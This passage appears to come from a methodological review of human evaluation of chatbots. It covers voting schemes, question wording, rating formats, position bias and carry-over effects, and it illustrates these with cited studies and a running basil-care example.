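The 93% is the share of conversations in which standard Blender won most of the turns from the second to the sixth. It won 82% of the individual votes on those turns. If the five votes in a conversation were independent, a model that won 82% of votes would win the majority in about 96% of conversations, so counting by conversation can account for the whole rise from 82% to 93%. Voting at every turn still gives the clearest result for this pair, but its advantage over the other methods is smaller than it looks in the table.

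Treating the highest win rate as the best result is also a problem. Smith and colleagues expected standard Blender to be the better model in every pair and looked for the method that favoured it most. That is reasonable for the comparison with the Reddit-only model, whose replies often didn't fit the conversation. It is less clearly reasonable when the models differ in reply length, because a method that makes length more visible will also pick up any preference for replies just because they are long.

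The per-turn votes depended heavily on which turn was judged. On the preference question, standard Blender won 40% of first replies against the version without a minimum length, but 74% of fifth replies. Against the smaller model it won 26% of first replies, perhaps because the smaller model more often answered "Hi!" with a greeting. Standard Blender would have lost both comparisons in a static test that used only conversation openings.

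In the single-model tests, marks for later replies predicted the rating of the whole conversation better than marks for earlier replies did, so the rating was not a simple average of the turns. This suggests that workers remembered the end of the chat best. A chatbot that starts well and then gets worse may therefore lose to one that starts badly and improves.

Self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself, produced the same winner as chats with people for all three pairs of chatbots on all three questions, though the win rates differed by up to 12 points. They save the cost of collecting conversations with people, which makes them useful for choosing between versions during development. But a chatbot talking to itself never has to deal with a person who changes the subject or misunderstands, so good self-chats are weak evidence that it can handle someone who does.

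### The best reply or every acceptable reply

When judges vote at every turn, the evaluator can ask them for the single best reply or for all the acceptable ones. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), a study at Amazon, compared these options using four chatbots built on GPT-2. Crowd workers chatted for at least ten turns. Some had to choose one of two replies at every turn. Others could tick both, one or neither, and if they ticked neither, the conversation continued with a random reply or one that the worker wrote.

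The baseline chatbot beat each of its three opponents by 22 to 24 points when workers had to choose one reply, but by only 6 to 12 points when they could choose any number. Liu and colleagues warn that a forced choice can exaggerate differences, because a worker who finds two replies equally good must still choose one.

Ties explain only part of the change, since workers who could tick both or neither still ticked exactly one reply in 80% to 90% of turns. In those turns, the baseline won about 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 61% to 62% under forced choice. Some of this difference may be chance, because each forced-choice result, from about 200 turns, has a margin of error of about 7 points.

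Forced choice needs an estimated 196 turns to detect a 10-point difference, compared with 667 for ticking all acceptable replies. Unlike forced choice, ticking also shows how often both chatbots fail, which happened in 3% to 9% of turns. An evaluator could use forced choice to decide which chatbot to release, but would need the ticking method to find out whether either is good enough.

Because the winning reply becomes part of the conversation, a chatbot that wins one turn might be more likely to win the next. Liu and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. When expert annotators read 60 of the conversations afterwards and judged the replies again, their agreement with the people who had taken part was only moderate (0.44 to 0.51).

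Showing one reply at a time worked worst. Workers accepted 94% of the replies from the smallest chatbot and 83% to 87% of those from the three larger ones, although the smallest had lost to the baseline in the direct comparisons. With a single reply on the screen, the researchers could not tell whether a high acceptance rate came from good replies or from workers who approved everything.

### Rating live conversations without a human reference

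Single-model ratings can be more dependable when the evaluator checks the workers. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had each crowd worker hold six conversations of at least ten messages each, on topics the worker chose. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun, stayed on topic or kept repeating itself.

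Five of the six partners were genuine chatbots. The other was deliberately bad, replying with random lines from a collection of dialogues in which a program had replaced some words with words from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if they were significantly lower for this chatbot than for the others. The check doesn't require workers to agree with each other or with a correct answer, and a worker who gives everything a high score fails it. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed. The researchers then adjusted the scores so that harsh and generous workers counted equally.

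When the whole experiment was repeated, the overall scores of the ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.969 between the two runs. This is impressive for conversations on freely chosen topics, but a high correlation is easier to get when some chatbots are much better than others. The two runs gave the same result on whether one chatbot was significantly better than another for 82% of the 45 pairs, or all but about eight. The least repeatable rating, with a correlation of 0.65, was for how obvious it was that the partner was a chatbot.

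The live ratings were also negatively correlated with word overlap. Ji and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the chatbots on recorded conversations, using the gold turns as references, and found a correlation of −0.88 with the live ratings. The chatbots whose wording was closest to the recorded human replies tended to be the ones people least enjoyed talking to. With only ten chatbots, five of which were variants of the other five, the exact figure means little, but the result gives no support for using overlap with gold turns as a substitute for live conversation.

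### What can replace the gold turn

These ratings rank ten chatbots but don't show how a person would have scored, because a live chat has no gold turn (a human reply to the same message). If Ana answers Chatbot 2's question with "on the kitchen windowsill", Ben never receives her message, so there is no reply from him to compare with the chatbot's.

One solution is to put a person in the chatbot's place and rate that conversation in the same way. Adiwardana and colleagues' score for people in conversation is a human baseline of this kind. An evaluator could similarly add a hidden human partner to the six conversations in Ji's design. But the person and the chatbot would be answering different messages, so a single pair of ratings would be weak evidence, and the evaluator would need many conversations to average out differences in topic and mood.

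When judges vote on whole conversations, the evaluator can show them a chat between two people next to a chat between a person and a chatbot. The choice of people then matters as much as the choice of gold turn does in a static test. Blender's chats came out about level with chats between colleagues at a technology company and slightly ahead of chats between crowd workers who didn't know each other, though chance could explain both differences.

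The closest thing to a gold turn in a live chat is a reply that a person writes on the spot. In one version of the Amazon test, workers who rejected both chatbots' replies wrote what the chatbot should have said. Liu and colleagues checked 33 of these human replies and judged 55% better than the rejected ones, 18% about as good, and the remaining quarter or so worse. The test produced human replies only for turns where workers rejected both chatbots' replies, and some workers seem to have accepted a poor reply to avoid writing a better one.

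## The question and the answers allowed

Raters' votes depend on what the evaluator asks, however much of the conversation they see. Most people would choose Chatbot 1, which tells Ana not to blame herself, if asked who is kinder to her, but Ben if asked who sounds like a friend typing on a phone. Readers can't tell which of these a win rate measures if it is published without its question. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (itself a leading question), argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how often papers omit the wording of their questions and to how framing can sway the answers.

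### Seeming human and winning the vote

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed raters pairs of answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. These were forum answers, not turns in a chat. In each pair, one answer came from the platform and the other from a language model. The raters were 100 university students who regularly used such sites. They first chose the answer that looked more like a real user's, then the one they would prefer to "like or endorse". They could not declare a tie. Every rater judged every pair and the majority decided each one, so the win rates below are shares of pairs, not of votes.

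The test covered three kinds of AI answer. For the first, a model wrote directly from a prompt. For the second, it also had a real answer to imitate. For the third, a program rewrote answers of the first kind to remove needless explanation.

| AI answers | AI answer seems more human | Raters prefer AI answer | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Imitating a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
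| Rewritten with less explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The direct answers lost almost every comparison when raters chose the more human answer, but won three in five when the same raters chose which of the same texts they preferred. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the majority picked a different answer for each question. For the direct answers, it was 76 of 134 pairs. In 74 of these, raters found the platform answer more human but preferred the AI's, and in the other 2 they found the AI's more human but preferred the platform answer.

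This doesn't mean that raters liked answers for seeming artificial. The gap between 6.7% and 60.4% guarantees a reversal rate of at least 53.7%. The published percentages imply that, across all 400 pairs, raters preferred the AI answer in 72 of the 84 pairs where it seemed more human (86%) and in 183 of the 316 where it seemed less human (58%). The AI answers won more often when they seemed more human, but they evidently had other advantages that mattered more.

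Zhang and colleagues warn that the first answer may have influenced the second because both questions appeared on the same page. A rater who has just said one text sounds human may want to favor the other text on the second question, which would widen the gap. She may also want to look consistent, which would narrow it. The instructions told raters to treat the questions separately, but giving each question to a different group would be safer. Only a very strong influence could produce the whole 54-point gap.

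Other studies also find that the two questions differ, but they disagree on the direction. *HumT DumT* (2025) used an automatic score for human-like tone to compare chatbot replies that people preferred with ones they rejected. In one dataset, the preferred replies were on average only 4% less human-like, and for greetings they were 3% more human-like. The ten raters in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) preferred human text in about half of cases. They generally preferred it where they could reliably recognise it, including in answers from Zhihu, one of the sites that Zhang and colleagues used. An evaluator therefore can't predict a vote on preference from a vote on humanness, or the reverse.

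Even "like or endorse" may not describe what people on these sites do. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for more popular answers, the models added more explicit reasoning. On the platforms, such reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional and expressive writing had a stronger positive one. Yet the students often preferred the models' answers, though they were carefully comparing two answers for a study rather than scrolling past many.

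### Helpful or natural

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar split in conversation, using Instagram messages donated by adolescents. A language model read the messages leading up to an insult or threat, chose a strategy such as empathy or a warning, and wrote one or two short replies in teenage style. Three young adults compared these with the teenager's own replies in 100 cases, without knowing which were which.

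Four of the questions were about helpfulness: which replies would do more to stop the harassment, calm the situation, strengthen the user's position, and help the user emotionally. The evaluators preferred the AI's replies in 80.2% of cases on these questions, excluding two ties. A fifth question was which replies sounded more natural in the conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the preference for the AI's replies on this question was 3.5% to 8.9%.

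Both results are believable. A teenager who has just been insulted may well insult the other person back, which sounds natural and makes things worse. But the helpfulness questions also suited the model. Its instructions were to prioritise calming the situation and giving emotional support, and two of the four questions were about those things. The teenagers had no such instructions. When a teenager hadn't replied at all, the researchers entered "Ignoring" as the human response. Nobody sent the AI's replies to a harasser, so the evaluators were predicting what would help.

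The evaluators initially interpreted the questions differently. Their average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after four meetings to discuss disagreements and settle how to read the questions. The 80.2% is therefore closer to one negotiated opinion than to three independent ones. If the evaluators had held these meetings on practice cases before the real votes, they could have agreed on how to read the questions and still judged the replies independently.

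### How ACUTE-EVAL asks its question

Some researchers have tried to find the best wording by experiment. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) did this as part of ACUTE-EVAL, their method for comparing whole conversations.

1. People chat with chatbot A, and others chat with chatbot B. Self-chats or chats between two people can take the place of either set.
2. A rater sees one conversation from each side on the same screen. The two speakers she has to compare appear in colour and their partners in grey, so that she doesn't reward a chatbot for having a lively partner.
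3. She answers a single question, such as "Which speaker sounds more human?", by choosing one of the two speakers. There is no tie. The evaluator encourages her to add a short reason.
4. Other raters do the same with other pairs of conversations. Each pair appears at most once and each rater judges only a few, which keeps one odd conversation or one odd person from deciding the result. (One of her comparisons is there only to check that she is paying attention.)
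5. The evaluator counts the votes and uses a binomial test to work out how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. With 100 votes, 61 to 39 passes the usual 5% threshold and 60 to 40 just misses it.

Before using the method, Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings for four criteria. They handpicked one pair of conversations for each of two tasks. In PersonaChat, speakers get to know each other while playing characters with given traits, and in Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker can look things up while discussing a topic. Each pair had one chat between two people and one with a weak chatbot that tended to repeat itself. About 20 raters answered each wording. Agreement is the share of raters who chose the more popular answer, so it can't fall below 50%.

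| Criterion | Wording with the highest agreement | Wording with the lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" (87.5%) | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" (82.5%) |
| Interestingness | Which is more interesting, if one is interesting and one is boring? (86.7%) | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" (69.6%) |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" (76.9%) | Which is human, if one is human and one is a bot? (71.4%) |
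| Knowledge | Which is more knowledgeable, if one is knowledgeable and one is ignorant? (100%) | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" (85.0%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that poor phrasing leads to much lower agreement, citing a range of 69.6% to 86.7% for interestingness. This is plausible, since a hurried rater used to picking the better speaker might do so even when asked who is more boring. But with 20 votes for each wording, the gap is only three or four votes. Two equally good wordings would differ by that much about one time in five, and the best and worst of four would do so more often. The experiment shows that wording is worth testing, but not which of these wordings is best.

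Choosing questions by agreement also changed what one of them was about. The question chosen for engagingness doesn't mention being engaging, and a rater might find a speaker captivating for five minutes but still not want a long conversation. Smith and colleagues used nearly the same wording in their comparison of five methods and called it a question about preference, which seems a better name.

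### What agreement can't show

Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters read a question as intended. Suppose 20 raters compare Ben's reply with Chatbot 1's and all say that Chatbot 1's is more accurate because it gives a definite lifespan for basil. They agree perfectly, but they have judged how confident the replies sound instead of how accurate they are.

In the wording test, a rater could have given the expected answer to almost every question by noticing which speaker repeated itself. A repetitive speaker is less interesting, less human and less pleasant to talk to for a long time, and it probably seems less knowledgeable too. High agreement may therefore show only that repetition is easy to see. The test used a single handpicked pair of conversations for each task, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from judgments on the four criteria.

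Li and colleagues also chose the pairs so that the human "should be judged as superior". This makes sense for finding out whether a question can detect an obvious difference, but it has two drawbacks. The wordings chosen this way are good at exposing the faults of a weak chatbot from 2019, and may be no use for telling apart two current models that rarely repeat themselves. They may also favour people. If one wording leads 90% of raters to choose the human and another leads 70%, the method keeps the first, even if it merely reminds raters of what they like about people and doesn't measure the criterion any better. An evaluator who then uses that wording to measure how far a chatbot lags behind humans could overstate the gap.

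Any such tilt can't have been very strong. With the chosen wording for engagingness, human speakers beat the best PersonaChat chatbot by only 53% to 47%, and one chatbot in the Wikipedia task beat people 52% to 48%. Li and colleagues also ran A/A tests, in which both sides come from the same system, on the best wordings for three of the criteria. The results were close to 50-50, so raters weren't just choosing the speaker on the left, but an A/A test can't show what raters think a question means.

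A better check is to change one thing at a time. An evaluator could correct only the claim in Chatbot 1's reply that basil lives for two weeks. The corrected version should get more votes when people are asked about accuracy, but not when they are asked about friendliness. Then she could keep the facts and remove the sympathy, which should reduce votes for friendliness but not for accuracy. Repeating this over a few dozen items would show whether the votes on each question depend only on the criterion it names.

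Even a well-chosen question may not make raters use the intended criterion. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes that a vehicle took through a simple game. The better route could be the one that collected more points or the one that involved better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended reading, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Training people in the intended reading worked more reliably, though it failed when they had to apply it to a new kind of game, perhaps because they were tired by then.

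### What each answer format leaves out

The evaluator also has to decide which answers raters can give. Six formats are common, and each leaves out something she might want to know.

| Format | What the rater does | What the evaluator can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two replies | Whether the rater cared which one won |
| Choice with ties | Picks a reply or declares a tie | Whether a tie means "both good", "both bad" or "no idea" |
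| Graded preference | Picks a point between "certainly A" and "certainly B" | Whether one rater's "certainly" is another's "likely" |
| Separate ratings | Gives each reply a score, often from 1 to 5 | Differences too small to change the score |
| Free scale | Gives each reply any number, often relative to a reference | What the number would have been without the reference |
| Best-worst ranking | Names the best and worst of several replies | How far apart they are, and whether the best is any good |

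Forced choice can exaggerate differences, as Liu and colleagues warned in their Amazon study. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer reply A, 10% prefer reply B and 30% have no preference. If those with no preference choose at random, A wins by about 75% to 25%, the same result as if everyone had a firm opinion and 75% preferred A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the way the question is asked. In data where people had rated the harmfulness of text, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Firm opinions may be rarer on value judgments like these than on a topic such as basil.

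Allowing ties means these raters don't have to pick a winner, but a plain "tie" can mean several things. The harassment study separated two of these by offering "No preference" and "Both response sets make things worse". The second option matters for safety because a chatbot that ties with an angry teenager has not done well if both replies are harmful.

A graded preference records how strongly the rater feels. In *HAL* (2026), a project to make chatbots more human-like, participants chatted with two chatbots and then chose one of five answers, from "Certainly A" through "Tie" to "Certainly B". To use the extra detail, an evaluator has to decide arbitrarily how many "likely" votes equal one "certainly". Reporting only wins and losses discards that detail. *HAL* also asked participants afterwards how they had decided what counted as human-like, which is an easy way to find out what question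 they thought they were answering.

### Ratings against choices

Rating each reply separately can show that both are bad, which a choice between them can't. Such ratings are also common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, which have a fixed number of steps. It also lists the objections that these scales are unintuitive, that raters agree poorly on them, and that most of the usual statistics don't suit them. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that raters may not see the steps as equal. If going from 1 to 2 is a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 5, a chatbot that scores 1 and 5 is not equivalent to one that scores 3 and 3, although their averages are the same.

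Ratings can also miss differences that a direct choice brings out. Li and colleagues compared two chatbots whose average ratings for humanness, in earlier work, had differed by 0.01 points. When raters chose between them, they picked one 64% of the time. However, the people who gave the ratings had talked with the chatbots themselves, while those who chose had only read transcripts, so the format was not the only difference. Choices did not always detect more differences than ratings. Of nine comparisons on engagingness that also had ratings, five were significant with ratings and only three with choices, when both were based on chats between people and chatbots. All nine were significant when raters chose between self-chats, in which each chatbot talks to itself.

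*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with side-by-side choices on the same answers from Alpaca, an early chatbot. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 were equal. The two formats gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

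Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the formats picked opposite winners. The ratings produced more ties (40.8% against 30.9%), as expected when raters have only seven numbers to choose from and use the high ones most. Some of the remaining mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. To measure that, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%. This rough comparison suggests that switching format may have added little to the disagreement that already exists between people.

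The format affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one program on ratings and another on choices, then had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people chose between answers, the program trained on choices improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were practically tied, at 4.3 points for the program trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compared ratings and choices for computer-generated gestures, found no strong evidence for preferring either.

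### Free scales and rankings

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tested four formats for judging chatbot replies. A separate group of 40 crowd workers used each format to judge three chatbots' replies in 50 Reddit conversations for readability and coherence (whether a reply fits the topic). One group used a six-point scale. Two groups could give each reply any score from 0 to 999, compared with a human reply that already had a score. For one of these groups, the human reply's score was always 100; for the other, a formula calculated it for each conversation. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst.

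The study reports two measures of how well raters match: consistency and agreement. If one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 4, 5 and 6, the raters are perfectly consistent, because their scores have the same order and spacing, but they don't agree. In each cell of the table, the first number is for readability and the second is for coherence.

| Format | Consistency | Agreement | Correlation between readability and coherence |
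|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Free scale, human reply always 100 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Free scale, calculated score for human reply | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that free scales give more consistent ratings than six-point scales or rankings. This clearly holds for the version with 100 as the fixed reference, although they report that its 0.95 for readability was not statistically significant. The other free scale did better than the six-point scale on readability but slightly worse on coherence. The six-point scale looks worst on agreement, which is lower when some raters are harsher than others. Rankings avoid this problem because every rater has to give out the same ranks, and the researchers' adjustment to the free-scale scores may have removed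 it there too.

The consistency figures also seem to be for the average of all 40 raters, because splitting the six-point group into faster and slower workers lowers consistency in both halves. Consistency should be much lower in a test with three raters per item.

The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the free scales. On the six-point scale, a readable reply was hardly more likely than another to be coherent. On the free scales, raters gave similar scores for readability and coherence. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect an anchoring effect, in which judgments shift towards the reference number. If raters start from 100 and adjust a little for general quality, they will match each other well but barely distinguish the two criteria the evaluator wanted to measure. The free scales also took longer, at about 43 minutes on average compared with 33 for the six-point scale and 32.5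 for ranking.

Rankings have done better in other tasks. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four items and names only the best and the worst, which settles every one of the six possible pairs except the middle two. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) used this to measure how positive or negative words and phrases are, and needed three judgments per term to match the reliability of ten ratings per term. But a rater can read four short terms quickly, while ranking four replies to Ana means keeping a conversation and four different suggestions in mind. With only three replies, as in Santhanam and Shaikh's test, naming the best and worst is the same as ranking them all.

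### Two instructions for the basil item

Naming a criterion does not define it. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* found more than 200 terms for aspects of quality in 165 papers on generated text. A definition can also include something unexpected. *BOLT* (2023), a paper on controlling what a language model writes, gives its raters a definition of fluency, two factors to weigh and examples of each. One of the factors is whether the sentence makes sense in its context, which Santhanam and Shaikh treated as a separate criterion.

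Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether Ben's reply or Chatbot 1's would do more for Ana's plant. A vague instruction might read:

> Read the conversation and the two replies. Which reply is better? Choose Reply 1 or Reply 2.

A rater could follow this and vote for Chatbot 1 because it is kind, or for Ben because he sounds real. A more precise instruction might read:

> Ana wants to keep her basil alive. Choose the reply that would help her more with this. A reply helps if acting on it would make the plant more likely to survive. Ignore spelling, length and friendliness. The more a false statement about plants could harm the basil if Ana believed it, the more you should count it against the reply. Ignore harmless mistakes. If you don't know whether an important statement is true, choose "Can't tell" instead of guessing. Choose "Equally helpful" only if both replies would help and you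 see no real difference. If neither would help, choose "Neither helps". Your options are Reply 1, Reply 2, Equally helpful, Neither helps, and Can't tell.

Under this instruction, a rater who knows that basil lives for months should vote for Ben, because Chatbot 1 tells Ana she did everything right, so she would treat the next plant the same way. A rater who doesn't know how long basil lives can say so, whereas under the vague instruction she would have voted despite being unsure.

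The precise instruction is not neutral either, because it rules out sympathy, which Ana may want. An evaluator who also cares about comfort should ask about it separately, preferably with different raters, and publish both results with the wording of each question. The evaluator should also try the instruction on a few people first, because raters may skim five options and three paragraphs. If many of them choose "Can't tell" for the basil item, the evaluator needs to find raters who know about plants or give the current ones a way to look things up.

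## How the pair is displayed: order, labels and a marked reference

The way replies are displayed on screen can favour one of them. Suppose an evaluator is comparing Ben's reply about the basil with Chatbot 2's. Ben's reply has to appear either first or second, and the evaluator can also mark it as the reference, perhaps with a score, or tell raters that a person wrote it. Each of these choices can change how raters vote, even though the replies stay the same.

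### A model of the position effect

A short formula shows what order can do and how to cancel it. Let a be the strength of the reply shown first, b the strength of the reply shown second, and d the advantage of coming first. If raters favour the second position, d is negative. If P is the probability that the first reply wins, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b + d

Statisticians call the left side the logit of P. It is 0 when P is 50%, positive when the first reply is more likely to win, and negative when the second is.

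Suppose that Ben's reply is stronger than Chatbot 2's by 0.4 and that coming first is worth 0.3.

- When Ben's reply comes first, its logit is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so it wins 67% of the votes.
- When Ben's reply comes second, Chatbot 2 gets the advantage. The logit for Ben's reply is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so it wins 52%.

The average of the two logits is 0.4, which is the true difference in strength, and half the gap between them is 0.3, which is d. Counterbalancing works because, when the evaluator shows each pair in both orders equally often, the position effect helps and hurts each reply equally. Different raters should see the two orders, because someone who sees the same pair again may remember her first answer.

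Most evaluators average the percentages instead of the logits. In this example that gives 59.7%, while a test with no position effect would give 59.9%. Averaging percentages pulls the result slightly towards 50%, but the stronger reply always stays above 50%.

Choosing the order of each pair at random works nearly as well in a large test. With 200 pairs, an unlucky draw might put the chatbot first in 114 and second in 86. If coming first adds 3 points to a reply's win rate, this imbalance adds less than half a point to the chatbot's overall result. Keeping one order throughout is a serious mistake, because the chatbot then gains or loses the full 3 points.

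Counterbalancing fully cancels the order effect only if coming first helps both replies equally. A long reply may lose more than a short one by coming second, because raters are tired by then. If coming first adds d₁ to the logit for Ben's reply and d₂ to the logit for the chatbot's, the average of the two logits is a − b + (d₁ − d₂)/2. We can't estimate d₁ − d₂ from votes on this one pair of systems, because the two orders give two measurements and there are three unknowns (a − b, d₁ and d₂).

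### How large the effect is in people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which paid raters read a request and two replies and had to choose the better reply. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar votes. The second reply won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%. In the rest, the votes averaged zero.

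Without the undecided pairs, the second reply won 41.6 / (41.6 + 36.5) = 53.3%. If position caused the whole gap, two equally good replies would split 53 to 47 in favor of the second, and d would be about −0.13. That gap is as large as some published wins over people, such as the re-ranked DialoGPT's 53 to 47 win over human comments on relevance, which also excludes neutral votes. A test that always showed the chatbot second could produce such a win even if the chatbot and human replies were equally good.

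The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because there were about 7,100 decided pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that raters may have been more impressed by whatever they read last. Raters also scored the second reply as more helpful in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. This fits the first explanation, but the raters could see both replies when they scored them, so reading order could have affected the scores too. Averaging tends to enlarge a small lean, so the effect on a single vote is probably smaller than 53 to 47 even if position explains the whole gap.

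Showing half the raters each pair in reverse would have separated the two explanations. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, has the same problem in its human comparison. The correct answer came second in most of the items people saw, so the share who chose the second answer partly measures how often they were right.

*Polyrating* (2024) avoids this problem by estimating every model's strength and the effect of position together. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a message and vote between two models' answers shown side by side. The position effect in these votes was 2.7 rating points, with a margin of error of 2.4. On the usual Elo scale, an effect of that size means two equally good answers would split the votes 50.4% to 49.6%. The gap in HelpSteer2-Preference would be about 23 points on the same scale.

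The difference may be partly because Arena visitors can declare a tie or say that both answers are bad, while the HelpSteer2 raters could avoid choosing only if neither reply was valid. Someone with no preference who has to choose may pick whichever reply is fresher in her mind. Arena visitors also vote on their own questions, so they may care more about the content.

A more direct test shows people the same pair in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in ten Indian languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the sides swapped. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average so, leaving ties aside, position decided at most about one pair in ten. Even if those verdicts all favoured the same side, equally good replies would split 55 to 45 at most, and some of the changed verdicts were probably ordinary indecision. The raters also had to explain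 each choice aloud, which may have made them more careful than most.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, also had people judge pairs in both orders. They counted how often a rater chose the first position both times and how often the second position both times. The larger figure was 20%. Koo and colleagues compare it with the roughly 25% that random choice would give, and by that standard people look unbiased.

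But that standard is misleading. Someone who tosses a coin picks the first position twice in a quarter of pairs and the second position twice in another quarter, so the coin favours neither. A position effect is revealed by the difference between these two figures, and for people the study gives only the larger one, 20%. The effect could therefore be anything from none, if the other figure was also 20%, to one position winning 60% of the votes, if the other figure was zero.

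The direction of the effect is unclear, as is its size. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) collected votes on pairs of answers shown in both orders. Their 20 experts leaned towards the second answer, but they judged only 200 comparisons, too few to measure a lean of a few percentage points. The paper is inconsistent about the crowd workers, describing them as almost unbiased in one place and reporting a notable preference for the first answer in another.

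Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) report in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a collection of 27,734 pairs. This is not evidence that display order had no effect, because the researchers took the votes from existing datasets and randomly decided afterwards which response to call the second. The result would be about 50% even if every voter had picked the response on the left.

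Most published position effects come from AI judges and shouldn't be applied to people. In the data from Wedgwood and colleagues, the AI judges, which did see the responses in the assigned order, chose the second 52% to 61% of the time. In *Polyrating*, the effect was 37.5 points for AI judges, about 14 times the human figure. In *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of two translations changed more than 30% of AI verdicts on individual criteria.

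When people are the judges, display order probably shifts the win rate by between almost nothing and about three percentage points in either direction. That is too small to explain a 60% win rate but large enough to decide a close contest. An evaluator may not know in advance whether the result will be close, but swapping the order takes so little effort that she has little reason not to do it.

### What an A/A test can detect

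An A/A test measures the position effect even when nobody knows which reply is better. The evaluator takes two replies by the same chatbot to the same context and puts them in random order. Neither position gets better replies on average, so a − b averages out to zero and only d remains. The replies need to differ in wording, because raters who see the same text twice will suspect something is odd. An evaluator could also use replies by two people, as long as she decides at random whose comes first.

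The three A/A tests by Li and colleagues came out close to 50-50, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of votes. With 100 votes and no position effect, the first position would normally get between 40 and 60. An evaluator needs about 2,200 votes, more than many whole studies collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 53-47 lean. A small A/A test can expose gross faults, such as raters who always click on the left or software that displays one side badly. It doesn't replace counterbalancing, because it can't rule out position effects as the cause of a two-point win.

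An A/A test also misses problems that arise only when the two sides differ. For example, if raters treat a long reply differently depending on where it appears, comparing two replies of similar length won't reveal it.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

The order of the items matters as well as the order within each pair. A rater may give a dull reply a high score after reading ten incoherent ones, but a low score after reading ten witty ones. According to Li and colleagues, the first systems that people rate influence their later ratings so strongly that scores from different papers are generally not comparable. Researchers who want to use ratings to compare a new chatbot with an old one therefore have to collect new ratings for both.

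Side-by-side comparison removes much of the effect that one item has on how a rater judges the next. If one item makes a rater harsher, she is harsher on both replies in the next pair, and the difference between them stays about the same. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a review of chatbot research at Facebook, gives this as an advantage of comparing conversations directly.

Some carry-over from one item to the next remains. A rater who has voted for the left side five times in a row may feel that the right side is due. If the item before Ana's contains an obvious falsehood, the rater may start looking for false claims and notice the one in Ana's item, that basil lives for two weeks, which she would otherwise have missed. She may also learn to recognise a chatbot that opens every reply with sympathy, and from then on vote for or against the chatbot instead of judging the reply.

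Even a quality check can affect how workers judge later pairs. In ACUTE-EVAL, each worker first compares a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and Li and colleagues discard the votes of anyone who prefers the chatbot. Every remaining worker has therefore started with a pair in which the person was clearly better. This could teach them to look for the faults of weak chatbots in later pairs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

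Randomising the order of items for each rater stops one item from always influencing the same neighbour. Giving each rater only a few items, as ACUTE-EVAL does, limits how much she can learn while rating, but the evaluator then has to recruit and check many more raters.

### A human reply with a score of 100

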